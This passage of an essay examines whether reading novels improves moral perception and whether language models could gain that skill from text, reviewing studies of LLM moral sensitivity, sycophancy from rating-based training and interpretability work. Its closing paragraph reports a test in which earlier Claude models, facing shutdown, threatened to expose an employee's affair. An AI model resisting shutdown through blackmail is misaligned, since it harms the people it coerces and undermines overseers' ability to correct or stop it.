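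Moral tests come closer to the subject. Dodell-Feder and colleagues used one in which participants read 24 very short stories and rated how permissible each action was. In the important stories, someone does harm by accident or tries to do harm and fails, and participants score higher if they give more weight to the intention. This is a reasonable test of whether they think intentions matter. But the wording of the stories already shows which features matter morally, a problem that also affects tests of language models. In ordinary life, most of the difficulty is in finding out what someone intended, especially if we want to think the worst of them.

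So the experiments neither confirm nor refute the fourth premise. They make it unwise to promise that assigning novels will make people noticeably more understanding, and Nussbaum's plans for educating citizens would need better support. They also provide little evidence about harm. Fewer than a fifth of the results that Wimmer and colleagues combined concerned undesirable effects, such as prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues mention research in which readers picked up false information from stories. They also mention a suggestion by one of the co-authors, the philosopher Gregory Currie, that feeling for fictional characters may sometimes leave people with less feeling for real ones. The suggestion is based on studies of moral licensing, in which people who think they have already been good allow themselves to behave a little worse, as a reader who has wept over a poor family in Dickens may feel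 that she has already done her share.

### How well-read people behave

Posner points out that people often described Germany as the most cultured nation in the world, and that cultured Germans served both the Kaiser and Hitler, many of them enthusiastically. Thomas Mann, whom he considers Germany's greatest novelist, publicly supported the German cause in the First World War. Posner also quotes the critic K. K. Ruthven, who sees no sign that professors of literature lead better lives than other people, and accuses them of "unbecoming virulence" about their colleagues' faults.

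The German example refutes the view that a literary education is enough to keep people from taking part in atrocities. Posner says that many Victorians believed something like this, but Nussbaum, Murdoch and Booth do not. The example would count against a more modest claim only if a comparison showed that, among Germans of the same age, class and politics, serious novel readers were no less willing to take part. "Culture" here also covers much besides novels, including opera and philosophy. And Mann fits Posner's argument poorly, because he made regular broadcasts to Germany against Hitler during the Second World War.

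Professors of literature are a better test in one respect, since few people have spent more hours with good novels. If hours were all that mattered, we would expect them to be unusually considerate colleagues. Jamieson could reply that professors often read to master a text, which is the habit he thinks prevents novels from doing any good. He may be right, but if someone can read novels for forty years without benefit because they read them in the wrong way, defenders of novels need to say what the right way is and how many readers manage it. Posner says that critics and English majors are no more moral than their peers, but he gives no figures. Ruthven's remark about virulence might apply just as well to academics in other fields, such as chemistry.

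Wimmer and colleagues also combined 114 studies that compared people's lifetime fiction reading with their scores on various tests. Reading was often estimated by how many novelists' names people recognised. It correlated fairly strongly with verbal ability, at 0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.26 with general mental ability, including intelligence, but only 0.11 with empathy and 0.08 with moral cognition, and the last was not reliably different from zero. Wimmer, Currie and Friend tested 150 university students for *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (2021) and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking.

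These numbers support Posner's doubts better than his anecdotes do. They suggest that keen readers know more words and score somewhat higher on tests of general mental ability, but differ very little from other people in empathy or moral thinking. Reading may not cause even the small correlation with empathy, since people already interested in others may be more likely to read novels.

### A direct test

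A study that tested the fourth premise directly would need participants with a reason to see somebody unfairly. Researchers could recruit adults who find it hard to like a particular colleague or relative by marriage, if that person also agrees to take part without learning why. They would randomly assign half the participants to spend a year reading novels such as *Middlemarch* and *The Golden Bowl*, and the other half to read thrillers of the same length. Dodell-Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of stories with science articles cannot separate the effect of fiction from the effect of reading about people. A comparison with thrillers would also test Nussbaum's claim that only some novels, because of their form, exercise perception.

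Three months after the last book, when any priming would have worn off, the researchers would ask each participant what the disliked person had been worried or pleased about lately, and how the participant knew. They would already have asked the disliked person privately about those worries and pleasures. Judges who did not know what each participant had read would then compare the answers. They should score only accuracy, because if they also rewarded warmth, a participant who had only become more indulgent, like Harriet Gavender, would do well.

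The researchers could also build a test from the example of the lecturer who failed to notice that his wife had stopped playing the piano. A month before the interviews, they would ask half the people in each group, chosen at random, to pay close attention to the person they disliked. If the readers of *Middlemarch* were more accurate only when they had been asked to look, novels would have given them a skill but no motive to use it. If they were more accurate without being asked, that would be strong evidence for the fourth premise. If they were no more accurate in either case, Nussbaum would have little reason to expect novels to make better citizens, although she and Booth could still say the year's reading was worthwhile in itself.

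Researchers could also learn from what participants do when nobody has told them that anything is going on. Dodell-Feder and colleagues tried something like this by having someone drop pencils to see who would help, but they left the test out of their analysis because data were missing for 36 per cent of the participants. Dropped pencils are also hard to overlook, so a better test would have a stranger in the waiting room show some quiet sign of distress, such as rereading a letter several times. The researchers would later ask the participant to describe everything about the room.

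Such a study would be expensive. It would need well over 1,102 people if the effect is as small as the earlier ones, and still more to compare participants the researchers asked to pay attention with those they did not. A fifth of the people who enrolled in the four-week experiment withdrew, some of them because of the pandemic, and a larger share would probably withdraw from a year of reading Henry James. The method also assumes that the disliked person knows what is on her own mind and will tell a researcher. It could not include M, because her daughter-in-law may be dead and unable to say whether M now sees her accurately.

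## Could a language model acquire it from text alone?

Developers train language models on more novels than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a model trained only on text has no family or social life. Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth did not discuss language models in the works where they made their case for novels, so we can only infer their answers from what they wrote about people. A few philosophers have recently addressed the subject directly.

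### What the training rewards

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) describe language models as next-word predictors. To estimate how likely "Call me Ishmael" is, an early program counted how often "me" followed "Call" in a collection of text, compared with "you" or "Polly". A modern model is instead a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns the preceding words into a probability for every possible next word. During training, another program compares these probabilities with the word that came next, scores the model, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score.

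The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Lower is better, and a model that was certain and right would score 0. For example, Nussbaum quotes a sentence from the gallery scene in *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie has hidden her face at the window, and Amerigo is coming towards her when they hear Charlotte's voice. James writes that "she was conscious of how that brought out his pale hard grimace". If a model is given everything up to "hard" and assigns "grimace" a probability of 0.2, with most of the rest going to "face", its score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 0.6, the score falls to 0.51.

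"Grimace" is a perceptive word because it suggests that Charlotte's voice hurts Amerigo. But if James had written "face", a model that gave "face" a probability of 0.6 would also have scored 0.51. So would a model that had memorized the sentence because it appeared often enough in the training data. A model can therefore score well on a perceptive word without having perceived anything. The score also counts every word equally. Going from 1.61 to 0.51 on "grimace" lowers the average over James's twelve words by only about 0.09, and getting better at predicting "of" could lower it as much.

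The score also measures agreement with the writer, who may be wrong about people. When a thriller gives its villain a scar, a model scores well by predicting the scar. This matters because developers train models mainly on writers other than Henry James. According to Roland and So, the first GPT model and Google's BERT both learned from a collection of about seven thousand novels that reflected the commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including a good deal of romance and fantasy. Nussbaum made her claims only for a few novels and thought that many others taught crude stereotypes.

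"Attention" in a language model differs from moral attention. As Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak explain in *Morality in AI* (2025), engineers use the term for a matrix calculation that determines how much each word contributes to the representation of another.

### Words and facts

Vocabulary is one of the easiest gains for a model to acquire. Suppose an aunt in one novel calls a girl who bursts into rooms "undignified", and a fond cousin in another calls a very similar girl "spontaneous". A model can predict both words well only by using the difference between the speakers. From many such passages it can learn which behaviour each thick concept fits, who tends to use the word, and how others respond. That covers most of what a person needs to use the word correctly, and Murdoch agreed that public rules govern such words.

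Murdoch also wanted people to get beyond ordinary usage. In a passage that Jamieson quotes, she appeals to the familiar experience of having a thought "stifled by a conventional description". Someone in this position rejects the obvious word because it does not fit the experience she is trying to describe. Next-word training favours the obvious word wherever writers usually choose it. When James writes "grimace", a model that predicted "face" gets a worse score, and the adjustment makes "grimace" more likely in similar passages. But it was James who rejected "face". Murdoch would probably say that the model had acquired the results of other people's struggles with language, though most of us acquired most of our words that way too.

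True beliefs about people are even easier to acquire from text. Many novelists, memoirists and advice columnists have written that people whose marriages are ending often say they are fine. Philosophers disagree about whether a model believes anything, but it can state this generalisation and apply it to a new case.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) is more sceptical. It concludes that when training improves a model's performance on moral tasks, the improvement comes from learning which words tend to occur together, whereas morality is a matter of pragmatics, or what people mean by their words in a particular situation. "I'm fine" means one thing from a friend who is dancing and another from Ruth in her coat. This is a good reason to distrust a model that has been given only the words "I'm fine", but a weaker one when the model has a chapter of a novel, because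 a novelist puts much of the situation into words too.

### Noticing

The best argument that a model could learn to notice is that some novels are hard to predict without tracking what the characters have noticed. Many readers of *Emma* skim the speech in which Miss Bates says who knew about the carriage, but training scores the model on every word of it. Mr Knightley's suspicions are then easier to predict if the model has kept track of who knew what. Similarly, a model that registered only the fact of the affair would predict that Maggie accuses Charlotte, when in fact she assures Charlotte that she has no complaint against her. To predict that lie, the model needs some record of what Maggie knows, what Charlotte fears she knows, and why Maggie would rather say nothing. Much of James's late fiction consists of such layers, so a model would have difficulty predicting hundreds of pages of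 it well without tracking them.

A model could instead learn the cruder rule that ladies in James seldom accuse each other. But the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks that models have learned something deeper. He used to believe that only human beings could perceive morally relevant facts, and as late as 2022 he thought it fanciful that any AI system could be good at moral reasoning. He now says that the best models appear to have this kind of perception, and that some of their moral understanding clearly comes from next-word prediction. He finds this puzzling because the text they learn from contains so much bad moral reasoning.

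Part of the explanation may be that a model can learn to notice from people who reason badly. To predict what a bully says next, it helps to notice which remark made his victim flinch. If so, training on such text could teach the skill without teaching any particular use of it, and a model could end up more like the manipulative Madame Merle than like Maggie.

The main argument on the other side is that the writer has already selected what matters. Lazar accepts this too, saying that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done "almost all the work of moral sensitivity". For this reason, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar co-wrote, objects to pre-highlighting, the practice of writing test cases so that the wording shows which features matter. A novel is much longer than a test case, but its author has still chosen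 what to mention. Human readers have the same problem, but they also face real situations in which they have to notice the morally important features for themselves.

Suppose the guest who stayed at the party asks a chatbot for advice the next day. He writes that his friend Ruth left early after saying she was fine, and he wonders whether to message her. He does not mention the coat because he never noticed it. The model cannot infer the detail about the coat from his account, however skilled it is with text, but it could ask whether Ruth had seemed settled while she was there, and that might make him remember. Noticing what a description leaves out is a part of the skill that text can teach. Readers of *The Remains of the Day* have to do this whenever the butler fails to mention his feelings.

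It may matter less that a language model has no eyes or ears if moral perception is largely a matter of attention. In *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022), Jonna Vance and Preston Werner argue that people's perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant properties. They distinguish this from "contentful" moral perception, in which the experience itself would present an act as, say, cruel. If moral perception consists in selecting the right things, a program that picks the one important line out of a long document at least does something similar. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) responds to their view, and Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that the evidence for it is better explained by cognition than by perception. Toribio is writing about human beings, but if they pick out what is morally relevant by thinking rather than by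 seeing, it is less obvious that a model needs senses to do so.

In James's sentence, for example, Maggie is conscious of her husband's grimace but, with her face buried, does not see it. She can imagine his expression because she has spent months watching him, whereas a model has only James's report of the grimace.

### A motive with nothing to overcome

Murdoch called human beings "anxiety-ridden animals" whose minds keep weaving a "falsifying veil" over the world, and by attention she meant the effort to see past it. A model has no son to lose to another woman and no social position to protect, so one might conclude that it already has the clear view that M, the jealous mother-in-law, was trying to reach. Nussbaum made a similar point in favour of readers, who can judge Maggie and Charlotte without their own jealousies interfering.

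McDowell seems to support this conclusion, since his virtuous person has nothing to overcome either. But Ruth matters to such a guest, and that silences his wish to stay at the party, whereas merely lacking the wish does not make anyone kind.

Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and thinks either can exist without the other. He remarks that people who want to behave better do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it. So even a model that perfectly understood every character in *The Golden Bowl* might lack the motive to look at them fairly.

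Language models may have a habit of flattery, which resembles what Murdoch says about bad art, that it consoles its audience by confirming their prejudices. After the first stage of training, developers commonly train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. If M wrote to a flattering chatbot that her poor son had married a vulgar girl, it might sympathise with her disappointment and help her describe it. The answer would be distorted in a direction that somebody wanted, which is how Murdoch thought fantasy works, but the vanity would be M's and not the chatbot's. The comparison with bad art therefore fits Murdoch's essays better than the idea that the model has an ego of its own, though it is an inference from them. It also suggests that the flattery would mainly harm M, who is less likely to say "Let me look again" after a fluent second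 opinion in her favour.

Falling back on stereotypes is a closer analogue. Murdoch said that false conceptions of people tend to be stereotyped and unconnected. A model that has three facts about a daughter-in-law and fills in the rest with what mothers-in-law in fiction usually think produces that kind of conception. The cause is partly different, because M clings to her cliché out of jealousy while the model repeats it because it is common. But M presumably learned the cliché from other people, as the model did.

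Bombaerts and colleagues suggest that developers could correct such habits by collecting pairs of answers to the same situation, one self-centred and one showing loving attention, and training the model to prefer the second. They think the analogy between this training and M's moral progress is quite strong, since both move in small steps towards a result that nobody could have specified at the start. However, the same method would make a model steadily more flattering if the preferred answers were the flattering ones, whereas M's progress begins when she suspects that she is being unfair. Murdoch thought people needed outside help too, so the model's need for it is no objection in itself. But M herself wants to be fair, whereas in the model's case the developers want this.

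A defender of the model could reply that we can judge a motive by the pressure it withstands. Suppose the trained model kept checking its first description of D against the details, even when M repeatedly said she wanted it to agree with her. It would then be hard to say what the model lacked, except that it sacrificed nothing by looking again.

### Knowing how it feels

A model trained on thousands of accounts of bereavement can probably predict which well-meant remarks will hurt a widow, which could make it as useful for this as someone who knew from experience. It could also compare far more accounts than a reader of a single novel, so it might be less likely to adopt one novelist's mistakes. But it has no grief of its own to compare them with, and there is no agreed way to find out whether a model feels anything.

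This problem is more serious if Nussbaum is right that feeling is part of seeing. A model that correctly listed every emotion in the gallery scene but felt none would then perceive the scene incompletely. Nussbaum also thinks compassion involves judging that the other person's suffering matters to one's own aims, and it is unclear whether a model has any aims that Charlotte's misery could matter to.

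*What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* gives another reason to think that emotions are necessary. It argues that emotions, but not patterns of attention, can explain moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with those she already holds. Huck Finn is a good example, since the memory of Jim's kindness stops him from sending the letter. If the argument is sound, a system with the right pattern of attention but no emotions might register all of Jim's kindness and still send the letter.

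Functionalists reply that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Fear, on this view, is roughly the state that danger causes and that narrows a creature's attention and makes it want to escape. Descriptions of loss could similarly cause an internal state in a model that changes which details it picks out and what it says next. Such a state would have some of the causes and effects of grief. Nussbaum's theory even helps the functionalist's case, because she treats emotions as responses that depend on beliefs about what matters, and it is easier to imagine a program having something like a belief than having a bodily feeling such as a lump in the throat.

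But grief has many other effects. It can last for years, spoil a holiday that has nothing to do with the dead person, and change what the mourner wants from life. A state that affected only a model's next few paragraphs would reproduce very little of this. The functionalist has shown that a model doesn't have to be made of flesh to meet Nussbaum's condition, but also that its state would need effects as broad and lasting as those of grief.

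Lazar reverses the question and asks what we might learn about moral theory from models. Sentimentalists believe that moral judgement depends on emotion. Lazar considers whether a system that feels nothing but judges moral cases well would be a counterexample, and whether sentimentalism would gain support if the system's judgements turned out to depend on functional equivalents of emotions. He leaves both questions open. The first result would not much threaten Nussbaum's view, since she could say that the system had reached the right answers without fully perceiving the cases, much as a dutiful man with no feeling for his daughter might still let her go.

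### Who keeps company with the book

Booth cared about what kind of people readers are while they read. Someone who takes ten hours to read *Dinner at the Homesick Restaurant* spends those hours wanting things for Tyler's characters. In training, a computer processes the same text very quickly and is scored on how well it predicts the words, whether or not anything wants the family to be reconciled. Unless someone experiences the training, nobody spends that time well or badly, so the main benefit Booth saw in reading does not arise.

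A model might still learn a lot about implied authors. Roland and So draw on the literary theorist James Phelan, who says that readers of fiction treat characters as people pursuing their own ends while remaining aware that the characters are "invented by someone for some purposes". Predicting *Huckleberry Finn* well requires information about both the characters' ends and the author's purposes, since Huck and the implied author disagree about whether helping Jim is a sin. But a model could learn what an implied author is like without forming a friendship with him, just as a biographer can learn what sort of company a man was without having been his friend.

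It is also unclear who the friend would be. Lazar describes a theory, which some of his group's research supports, that a model after its first training is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and that later training makes one of them dominant. If so, the helpful assistant that now discusses Twain with users had not yet emerged when developers trained the model on Twain.

Text can give a model the judgements of many other readers, which are one part of coduction. Developers can include the essays of Rhett Jones and Julius Lester in the training data along with *Huckleberry Finn*, the novel they criticise. But when Booth compared his judgement with theirs, he had long loved the book and could feel how badly that experience fitted their objections. A model has no such experience of the novel, separate from what critics have said about it. Text also doesn't include every reader. Paul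 Moses made his objection in a staff room, and it reached a wider public because Booth wrote about it twenty-five years later.

Conversation could supply some of what is missing, since a user who had felt what Moses felt could tell the model so. But coduction requires someone who holds a judgement firmly enough that changing it would matter, and Lazar observes that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. If a chatbot agreed first with Moses and then with his colleagues, neither would have gained another reader to compare judgements with.

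### M's memory and M's diary

Murdoch's example of M and D may be the best argument that text is enough. M improves her view of D while D is absent, simply by finding better words for what she already knows. If that is moral progress, then at least one kind needs no further contact with the person concerned, and a model that redescribes D from a written account seems to be doing the same thing. Murdoch did not use the example this way, since she sent D abroad to answer the behaviourists.

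Bombaerts and colleagues propose to express M's redescription as arithmetic. Models represent words as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space. In some of these spaces, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The researchers would subtract the position of "noisy" from that of "gay", which Murdoch used to mean cheerful, do the same for three more of M's word pairs, and average the four differences. They call the result a "loving attention vector". Adding it to the representation of a person is supposed to approximate how someone would see that person with loving attention.

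The proposal is theoretical. Bombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that unselfing is hard to capture computationally, that Murdoch gives little guidance on how to respond lovingly to a violent dictator, and that the method risks reducing a profound moral practice to "mere stylistic preference adjustment".

That last worry seems right. M's new words are an improvement only because they fit D, but the vector is the same whoever it is added to. It would presumably also turn Gilbert Osmond's coldness into reserve and his snobbery into good taste, which is roughly the mistake Isabel Archer made when she married him.

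A model could do much better than this if it had a detailed record. Suppose M kept a diary during the years when she despised D. In one entry, she complains that D burst in, talking loudly, while M was entertaining a guest. Given the whole diary, a model might point out that M sounds jealous, that she offers little evidence that D is vulgar, and that "spontaneous" fits D's behaviour at least as well as "undignified". It might do so long before M did, because it would not be jealous of D.

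But M can also remember the afternoon. The guest had been sitting in nervous silence and started to laugh when D came in. M left that out of the diary because she was thinking only about D's manners at the time. This memory makes "spontaneous" more accurate, not just kinder. Murdoch stipulates that M receives no new information, but M already has years of information that she never put into words, while the model has only what she thought worth writing down when she was being unfair.

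As Jamieson explains, Murdoch thought that the meaning of a moral concept becomes "partly a function of the user's history", so M's idea of love at forty depends on what happened to her at twenty. A model's use of "love" also has a history, but it consists of what people wrote at different ages and in different states of mind. Some of them wrote novels about being wrong, so a model can learn that people's ideas of love change, and often how. The model also made many mistakes of its own in training, but they were only mistakes in predicting the next word.

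How much this matters depends on how complete the record is. If M's diary recorded everything she saw and heard, including what did not interest her, a model could find the laughing guest there, and only the difference in their histories would remain. But people seldom keep such a full record of anyone, least of all someone they dislike.

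## What tests of language models have found

M's diary would give a model years of D's behaviour to search. Most tests of moral judgement give it only a few sentences, which usually highlight the morally relevant features. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues tried to find out how much this helps models. They were interested in moral sensitivity, the ability to find those features when a description does not flag them.

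### What a test case gives away

Anyone who writes a test case has to choose one description of a situation out of endlessly many. Kilov and colleagues list five things that writers do at this stage, which together make up pre-highlighting:

1. They keep only details whose moral importance nobody could miss.
2. They use words such as "steal", "lie" and "save", which already contain a judgement.
3. They present the situation as a dilemma, typically ending with a question that forces a choice.
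4. They leave out anything eye-catching that does not matter, such as the weather or the furniture.
5. They rely on the ordinary expectation that people mention things for a reason, so whatever is left in the story must matter.

A writer who treated Ruth's evening this way might write, "Ruth is hiding her distress at a party because her husband has left her. Should her friend comfort her, or stay for the speeches?" The guest who never noticed anything could easily answer that question. It leaves out the coat, the curtains and the man telling a long anecdote in the corner. Novelists also rely on readers to assume that details matter, but James does not end the gallery scene by asking what Maggie should do.

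### Twelve published cases and twelve new ones

The researchers' first experiment used twelve cases from four published collections. One was the old dilemma of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who cannot afford the drug that would save her. In another, Emma, who reviews technology for a large online following, finds a company's new product poor and potentially harmful. The case ends by asking whether she should criticise it publicly or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company.

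Six language models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about these cases. They named up to five features that the person in the story should consider, divided 100 points among them by importance, and explained why each mattered. They then said what the person should do and what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each question.

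The researchers turned these choices into a score for each model, with the public's answers set at zero. The scores are log-odds, so GPT-4o's +0.33 for identifying what mattered means raters would prefer its list to the human one about 58 times in 100. Four of the six models reliably beat the public on this question, and none did reliably worse on any of the five questions.

The second experiment used cases that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The researchers began with 30 narratives from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o reword them, partly to remove morally loaded language. A moral philosopher then picked the best twelve. In one of these, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. It is a warm day after rain, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes,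 and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable and tells his boss what else he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone.

Ethan went there to think about a cat, so the reader has to see that the children matter more. His case tests noticing much better than Emma's, although the boss's instruction is a large hint.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and 586 new raters compared the results. The table shows the scores for identifying what mattered, relative to lay people's scores.

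| Who answered | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No reliable difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No reliable difference |

A score of −0.35 means raters would prefer Claude's list to a lay person's about 41 times in 100. Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing the features. But no model did reliably worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better than lay people at identifying what other information would help. The models that fell behind were therefore roughly like the guest who stayed at Ruth's party, whose principles were fine.

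### How far to trust the reversal

Style probably affected the ratings, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Models write fluently, and members of the public often do not. But the models were just as fluent in the second experiment, so fluency cannot explain why three of them then lost.

The human answers are a bigger problem. Between four and six people answered each published case, and the researchers kept only the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. "Lay people" in the table therefore means thoughtful lay people. The second experiment also used a new group of 22, and if this group included better writers, the models would seem to have got worse even if they hadn't changed. Each experiment had only twelve cases, with one human answer to each, so a few unusually good answers could noticeably change the results.

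The philosophers' result is puzzling. Perhaps training in moral philosophy does not help people notice things, which would not have surprised Murdoch. Or perhaps the raters could not recognise a more perceptive answer. If a philosopher mentioned something a rater had missed, the rater might have thought it far-fetched. In that case the test can detect a model that overlooks what most people would see, but not the sort of perception Nussbaum admires in Maggie.

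The new cases still give models some of the help that the old ones did. Eleven of the twelve end by asking what someone should do, which signals that there is something to find. The irrelevant details are also often easy to dismiss, such as a dying grandmother's blue hair and the sheets that "lay neat on her". A detail that might have mattered, such as a guest leaving early to catch a train, is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o also helped to write the cases and was one of the models tested on them.

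Developers have since replaced all six models, so the scores say little about current ones.

### Later models

Some of the same researchers have tested newer models, with more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distractions that should make no moral difference: an unrelated emotional anecdote before the case, irrelevant details scattered through it, or somebody else's conversation with a chatbot before it. A model that reliably identifies the morally relevant features should give much the same list each time.

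To compare two lists without relying on anyone's moral judgement, the researchers used a program that turns each item into a series of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each item with the closest one on the other list and averaged the results, where 1 means identical lists. The averages ran from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but seem to have changed the content very little. A much smaller model, included as a check on the method, did far worse.

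This is good evidence that the newer models are hard to distract, but weaker evidence that they notice well, because a model that overlooked the same thing every time would also get a high score. Kilov and colleagues note that a model producing the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable. The average score can also stay high when a model drops something important. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ruth's evening and, after a distraction, repeats nine of them closely, at 0.85 each, but drops the coat, for which the nearest match is only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, well within the range that counted as success.

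The moral features of these cases were also highlighted more heavily than those of the 2025 cases. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 for stories with "a clear moral tension", rejected those with too little moral vocabulary, and favoured the clearest of the rest. This suited their aim of starting with cases the models would understand and then testing whether noise confused them. But no people answered these cases, so we cannot tell from the results whether the newer models do better than the lay people who beat three of the older ones.

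Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reach a similarly hopeful conclusion with a different test. An earlier project had asked philosophers to write marking schemes for moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis should mention. Essays by leading models earned only about 70 per cent of the marks. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, because nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. They instead asked the models to write marking schemes themselves. Three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, as scored by an automated judge.

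However, four much smaller models covered between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 85.7, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either noticing what matters in a dilemma is easy enough for a very modest program, or a model can score well mostly by listing many of the usual considerations. The second seems more likely, because the small models fell well behind on essays about the same dilemmas. For McDowell, in any case, the skill lies in seeing which consideration to act on, and a list of thirty could include that consideration without showing that the model knew it was the one to act on.

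Lazar is an author of all three papers. The more optimistic results come partly from better models and partly from easier, or at least different, questions. Nobody seems to have tested 2026 models on the 2025 cases and compared them with a new group of people.

### Foul smells and picnics

A model could list the right features and still let something irrelevant affect its decision. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took this idea from psychology experiments in which people seemed more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, since that might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

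In one study, researchers put pleasant and unpleasant texts in front of moral questions, including easy ones such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant text, Llama 3.2 3B was on average over 30 per cent less likely to choose the decent action in the easy cases. But this model got worse after every kind of text, including the pleasant ones, so the added text may have disrupted its answers regardless of tone. The other two small models more often followed the expected pattern, with harsher judgements after unpleasant texts. For GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

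Murdoch would recognise the human version of this failing, in which someone broods over a bad smell or a slight and then judges the next person harshly. The models' errors resemble this behaviour, though the experiment gives no evidence that a model was in a bad mood. The 2026 study of eight larger models used the same texts and found that the models' lists of features hardly changed, but it didn't test their decisions. The two results are compatible because a model might list the same features after reading about a foul smell and still choose differently.

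### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers can also look inside a model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 fairly small models whose inner workings are open to inspection. A model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". To find which parts of the model produce the answer, researchers run it on two phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. They then copy the output of a single part from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that part helped to produce it.

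Other researchers had used methods like this to identify "moral" parts of models. Liga and colleagues pointed out that such a part might respond to morality, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally". So they wrote other pairs of phrases about manners, prudence, taste and evidence, such as interrupting a speaker or skipping a safety check, and tested all the pairs with and without the word "morally".

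The ten parts of each model that changed its moral answers also changed its answers about rudeness and imprudence. When the prompt included the word "morally", these parts accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs. Without that word, their share for moral pairs was nine-tenths of their share for the others. In longer examples that the researchers had not written, removing the ten parts reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by more than a third, while removing ten similar parts at random reduced it by at most 3 per cent.

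Another method breaks a model's internal state down into simpler features, but the features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. The models still had information about which standard was relevant. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model agreed with human annotators at least 81 per cent of the time.

The tests did not find a moral sense inside the model, which uses the same mechanisms to judge cruelty and bad manners. Murdoch did not believe that people have a moral sense either, so this result is not a counterexample to her view.

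The experiment is weaker evidence about noticing. A phrase about mocking a crying child is only a few words long and already singles out the cruelty, so it is close to the extreme of pre-highlighting. The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone looking for moral sensitivity inside a model, because something that responds to the word "morally" would not help at Ruth's party, where nobody used that word.

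### What novels add to a small model

None of these experiments varied the models' training data. Roland and So did, using BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. They trained one copy on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, so that both were trained on the same amount of text.

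On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, the copy without novels correctly guessed 65 per cent of the hidden words and the copy with novels 63 per cent. But the copy with novels was better at a couple of dozen words, including "she", "you", "could", "know", "want" and "eyes". It was worse at some proper names. Roland and So conclude that novels helped it keep track of people through a passage and handle talk about what might happen and what people want.

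On unseen novels, the copy trained on novels correctly guessed 66 per cent of the words, and the other copy 54 per cent. Roland and So looked for the passages where training on novels had helped most, and chose the top one from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and most came at a turning point in the story. In their main example, from a romance called *The Courage to Love*, a man reluctantly agrees to leave a woman's hospital bedside. He clenches his jaw, which the narrator calls "a telltale sign he wanted to argue".

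A model can learn from this sentence that a clenched jaw may mean suppressed disagreement, which is true and worth knowing. But the narrator points out the sign and explains it, whereas James might have mentioned the jaw and left the reader to work out what it meant. The novels were the same sort of commercial fiction that the original BERT learned from, and Roland and So did not test whether the novels made the model more perceptive.

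It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fiction itself. Wikipedia articles contain very little conversation, so a collection of private letters or online chat might have taught BERT just as much about "you" and "could". Still, comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on novels is the right way to find out what novels contribute.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

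The most striking evidence that stories can change a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one test, a model acting as an office assistant reads company emails showing that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Earlier versions of Claude often threatened to reveal the affair.

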